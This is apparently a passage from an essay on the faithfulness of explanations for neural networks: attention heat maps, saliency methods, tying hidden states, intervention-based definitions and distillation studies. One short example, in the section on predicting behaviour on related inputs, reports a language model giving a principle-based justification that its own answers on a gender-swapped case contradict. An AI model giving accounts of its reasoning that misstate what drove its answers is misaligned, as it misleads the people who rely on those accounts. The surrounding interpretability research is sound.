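|---|---|---|
| All on the full stop (the teacher's own) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.58 |
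| All on "funny" | 4 | 0.98 |

Suppose the teacher puts all its attention on the full stop. Its prediction then depends entirely on the attention weights, and they correctly identify the hidden state that the output layer used. But the weights are useless to a student that scores each word separately, because a full stop has the same score in every review. If the teacher always attends this way, the student gives every review the same answer and can do no better than choose the more common class. A student that processes context might use the same weights well, since it could learn to represent the sentence's meaning in the hidden state at the full stop.

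Language models store summaries at punctuation marks. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and had it predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about a gala. They replaced some of the value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, and held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift its attention to other tokens. Replacing the vectors at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37%.

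Punctuation mattered more when the information was further away. With no extra text after each preference, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens added there, the ratio was 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues found the same in real film reviews. They selected SST sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, then erased the sentiment direction from its hidden states. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they erased it everywhere, and to 82% when they erased it only at commas.

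The summaries can be detailed. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) treats the hidden state at a full stop as a sum of vectors, one for each word in its grammatical position. Subtracting one noun's vector and adding another's changed the model's output as if the sentence had contained the new noun. These edits succeeded nearly as often as the model got the task right on unedited sentences.

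Not every model depends on full stops in this way. Chauhan and colleagues swapped the hidden state at the first full stop between two prompts, then asked about the sentence before that full stop in the other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, about 20% of answers followed the swapped state in most layers, but about 60% did in layer 4. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

A guide can therefore be either useful or faithful without being both. Whether the second teacher's heat map is a good explanation also depends on what the reader wants from it. The map accurately shows which hidden state the output layer used, but it doesn't show that "never" determined the output.

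### Explanations for people and for developers

Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that the answer depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. They cite definitions under which an explanation only has to give a plausible account of a decision. People explain their own past actions this way, with reasons that may not match what happened in their brains. By this standard the first teacher's heat map does well, since a reader can see at once why the review counts as negative.

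Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this standard has a drawback. Plausibility is a matter of human judgement, so researchers have to test it on people and cannot use a student network instead. For readers who want to know whether large weights led the model to its prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter offer their experiments only as proxies.

Making a heat map more plausible may not make it more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a network that identifies three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. Its heat maps came from gradients, not attention. An extra loss term trained the network to keep its heat maps consistent under flips and crops of the image. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%.

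Tests of faithfulness showed no clear improvement. The new heat maps scored better when the researchers restored the highlighted pixels to a blank image first (0.78 against 0.73), but worse when they deleted those pixels first (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). A third test showed no difference. The changes were smaller than the variation between splits of the patients, so the results do not show that faithfulness got worse either. Akter and colleagues also note that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a model does this, a heat map that moves onto the tumour might reassure a doctor while describing the model less accurately.

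Bastings and Filippova start from a narrower purpose. They observe that most papers in the attention debate want to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and that the intended reader is usually a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. For that purpose they recommend saliency methods, which measure each word's effect along the whole path from the input to the output. One simple method multiplies the gradient of the output $f$ by the word's vector $x_i$:

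$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

The multiplication matters because a gradient measures only sensitivity. If the output is $5x$ and $x$ is 0, the gradient is 5 but the saliency is 0, since $x$ contributed nothing to this output. Leave-one-out, which Jain and Wallace compared with attention, is another saliency method.

These methods can handle both invented teachers. In "Never funny.", the gradient passes through the full stop's hidden state back to "never" and "funny". In the review with a rating, deleting "3/10" would reveal what the teacher relied on. A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, so computing effort is no reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did, even though attention weights first became popular as explanations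 in translation. They also note that developers can train a model to show little attention to words it still uses.

They acknowledge that saliency has weaknesses too. A text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods are unreliable, and a list of scores for single words cannot describe how words combine. Their argument is still convincing on the question of which words mattered, because attention weights leave out everything that happened before the attention layer. It also shows that a more useful guide need not be more faithful, since attention highlights taught Pruthi and colleagues' BERT students more than highlights from integrated gradients, a saliency method.

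### Tying hidden states to their words

Instead of replacing attention, developers can change the teacher so that its weights are easier to interpret. Tutek and Šnajder blame the misleading heat maps on hidden states that have lost touch with their own words. One of their remedies, called tying, adds a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the vector $x_t$ of its word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

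Here $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty. If tying works, shuffling the trained classifier's attention weights should hurt its performance more, because other hidden states can no longer replace the ones it attended to. The table shows average results over five training runs.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Points lost by shuffling, ordinary | Points lost by shuffling, tied |
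|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most about one point and made the classifiers depend much more on their attention weights. It also left fewer hidden states that could determine the prediction on their own. The average probability of the correct class from a single hidden state fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News and from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST.

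Some of the losses exaggerate the effect. With equal weights, the tied IMDB classifier's F1 fell 56 points to about 31. Random guessing would score about 50 on this balanced dataset, so the classifier must have labelled most reviews negative, and part of the loss comes from this general shift towards one class.

Another of their experiments helps explain why tying works. They attached each word's vector to its hidden state, which guaranteed that the state contained information about the word. On SST, shuffling this classifier's attention weights lowered its score by only 4.7 points, slightly less than for the ordinary classifier. Keeping the word in the hidden state is evidently not enough if the rest of the state can still determine the prediction, and the penalty also restricts what else the state can hold.

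Tying would rule out the full-stop teacher if the penalty were strong enough, because a hidden state close to the vector for a full stop can't also hold much of a summary. But the resulting heat map explains only the tied classifier, so it doesn't help a developer understand a model already in use. Tutek and Šnajder call the method "by no means foolproof". Its benefits tended to shrink in networks with two or three layers, though they regard those results as preliminary. A transfer test could add useful evidence, because if a tied teacher's hidden states stand for their words, its attention weights should guide a word-by-word student better than an ordinary teacher's do.

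### Predicting behaviour on related inputs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether someone who has read it can better anticipate the model's answers in similar cases. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age.

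They tested the explanations that 18 language models wrote for their own answers, not attention weights. Five other models tried to predict each model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

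If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.25. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of this gain requires access to the model's internals by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 0.359 to 0.317. In all five families, the replacements achieved at least 88% of the gain. Models' own explanations were slightly better, but most of the predictive value did not require access to the model's internals. This result resembles the case of the first invented teacher, whose weights help because they mark words that suit the task.

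The average also obscures the roughly 5% to 15% of cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight on the principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

Applied to heat maps, this standard can distinguish teachers that a student's score cannot. If a heat map highlights "dull" in a review that also gives a rating of "3/10", a reader would expect the verdict to change when "dull" is replaced with "brilliant". Only a teacher that relied on "dull" would change its verdict. Ordinary test reviews rarely separate the two clues, because dull films usually get low ratings, so the test needs related inputs that do. Mayne and colleagues took their related inputs from real data because artificial changes can produce descriptions of patients who could not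 exist, but real data may contain few inputs that separate the clues.

### Interventions on the teacher

Others demand direct experiments on the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention maps can suggest how a model works, but only changing the model can show what drives its behaviour. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies this approach to GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, unchanged behaviour might only mean that the intervention failed to move the attention.

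*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the demand into a definition. An explanation is faithful for a particular model, a set of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$. Its scores must predict the effect of every intervention to within the tolerance:

$$\big|\,\text{predicted effect}(I) - \text{observed effect}(I)\,\big| \le \xi \quad \text{for every } I \in \mathcal{I}$$

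The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for these interventions. Specifying the interventions removes much of the confusion about the invented teachers, because the same heat map can pass with one set of interventions and fail with another.

| Teacher | Weights help the student | Heat map predicts the effect of moving attention | Heat map predicts the effect of deleting words |
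|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the tone of "dull" everywhere | yes | no | yes |
| Copies the rating "3/10" everywhere | yes | no | no |
| Summarises the sentence at the full stop | no | yes | no |

The requirement about training is hard to meet. An ordinary classifier is not trained with shuffled attention weights, so Jain and Wallace's tests would not qualify. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to those tests. A developer could meet the requirement by randomly changing the attention weights during training, but this would again produce a different teacher.

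Interventions can also mislead when heads can substitute for one another, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Kadem and Zheng point out that importance then belongs to the combination of heads rather than to any single head. Bastings and Filippova report a more basic objection from Grimsley and colleagues (2020), that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it without changing something else in the network. This objection is more of a problem for transformers than for the classifiers in the original dispute. Jain and Wallace could change the attention weights and keep every hidden state fixed, whereas a change in an early transformer layer alters the hidden states and attention of all later layers.

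### Whether matching outputs brings matching attention

If students trained only on a teacher's outputs always developed the same attention patterns as the teacher, those patterns would look less like an arbitrary choice among many. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The student was trained to predict text and to match the teacher's output probabilities, with no loss term for attention.

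On 1,000 children's stories, the average cosine similarity between the two models' attention maps was 0.894 when the researchers matched layers by relative depth, so that the student's last layer corresponded to the teacher's last. It was 0.631 when they matched layers by number. But DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2, and matching by depth pairs each student layer with roughly the teacher layer it came from. Much of the similarity may therefore have been there before training began.

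The same problem affects their most striking result. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2, the teacher, did so in 94.0% of cases, and DistilGPT-2, the student, in 87.3%. The attention of a head in the student's layer 4 had an average correlation of 0.945 with that of the head in the teacher's layer 9 that compares the years. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student actively moved this mechanism to an earlier layer. However, both heads have the same number within their layers, and the matching by depth pairs those two layers, so the student may instead have kept a head it received at the start.

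Another task shows that similar attention does not guarantee the same function. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in 94.8% of cases, but DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. One DistilGPT-2 head had a correlation of 0.65 with a GPT-2 head that attends to the right name, yet it did not favour that name. This is possible because two attention maps can be similar overall but differ on the few weights that decide the answer.

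In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same two models on number sequences hidden in short sentences. They found that the student had kept some of the teacher's attention heads and lost others, including one that responds to repeated elements. The student also relied more heavily on the parts that remained. They saw similar changes in pairs of BERT and Llama models.

DistilGPT-2 also does not closely imitate GPT-2's outputs. Its perplexity on the stories was 17.6, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2, its teacher. A better test would train several students from random parameters until their outputs closely matched the teacher's, and train similar models only on text. If the students' attention was more similar to the teacher's than the text-only models' attention was, the difference would come from learning the teacher's outputs.
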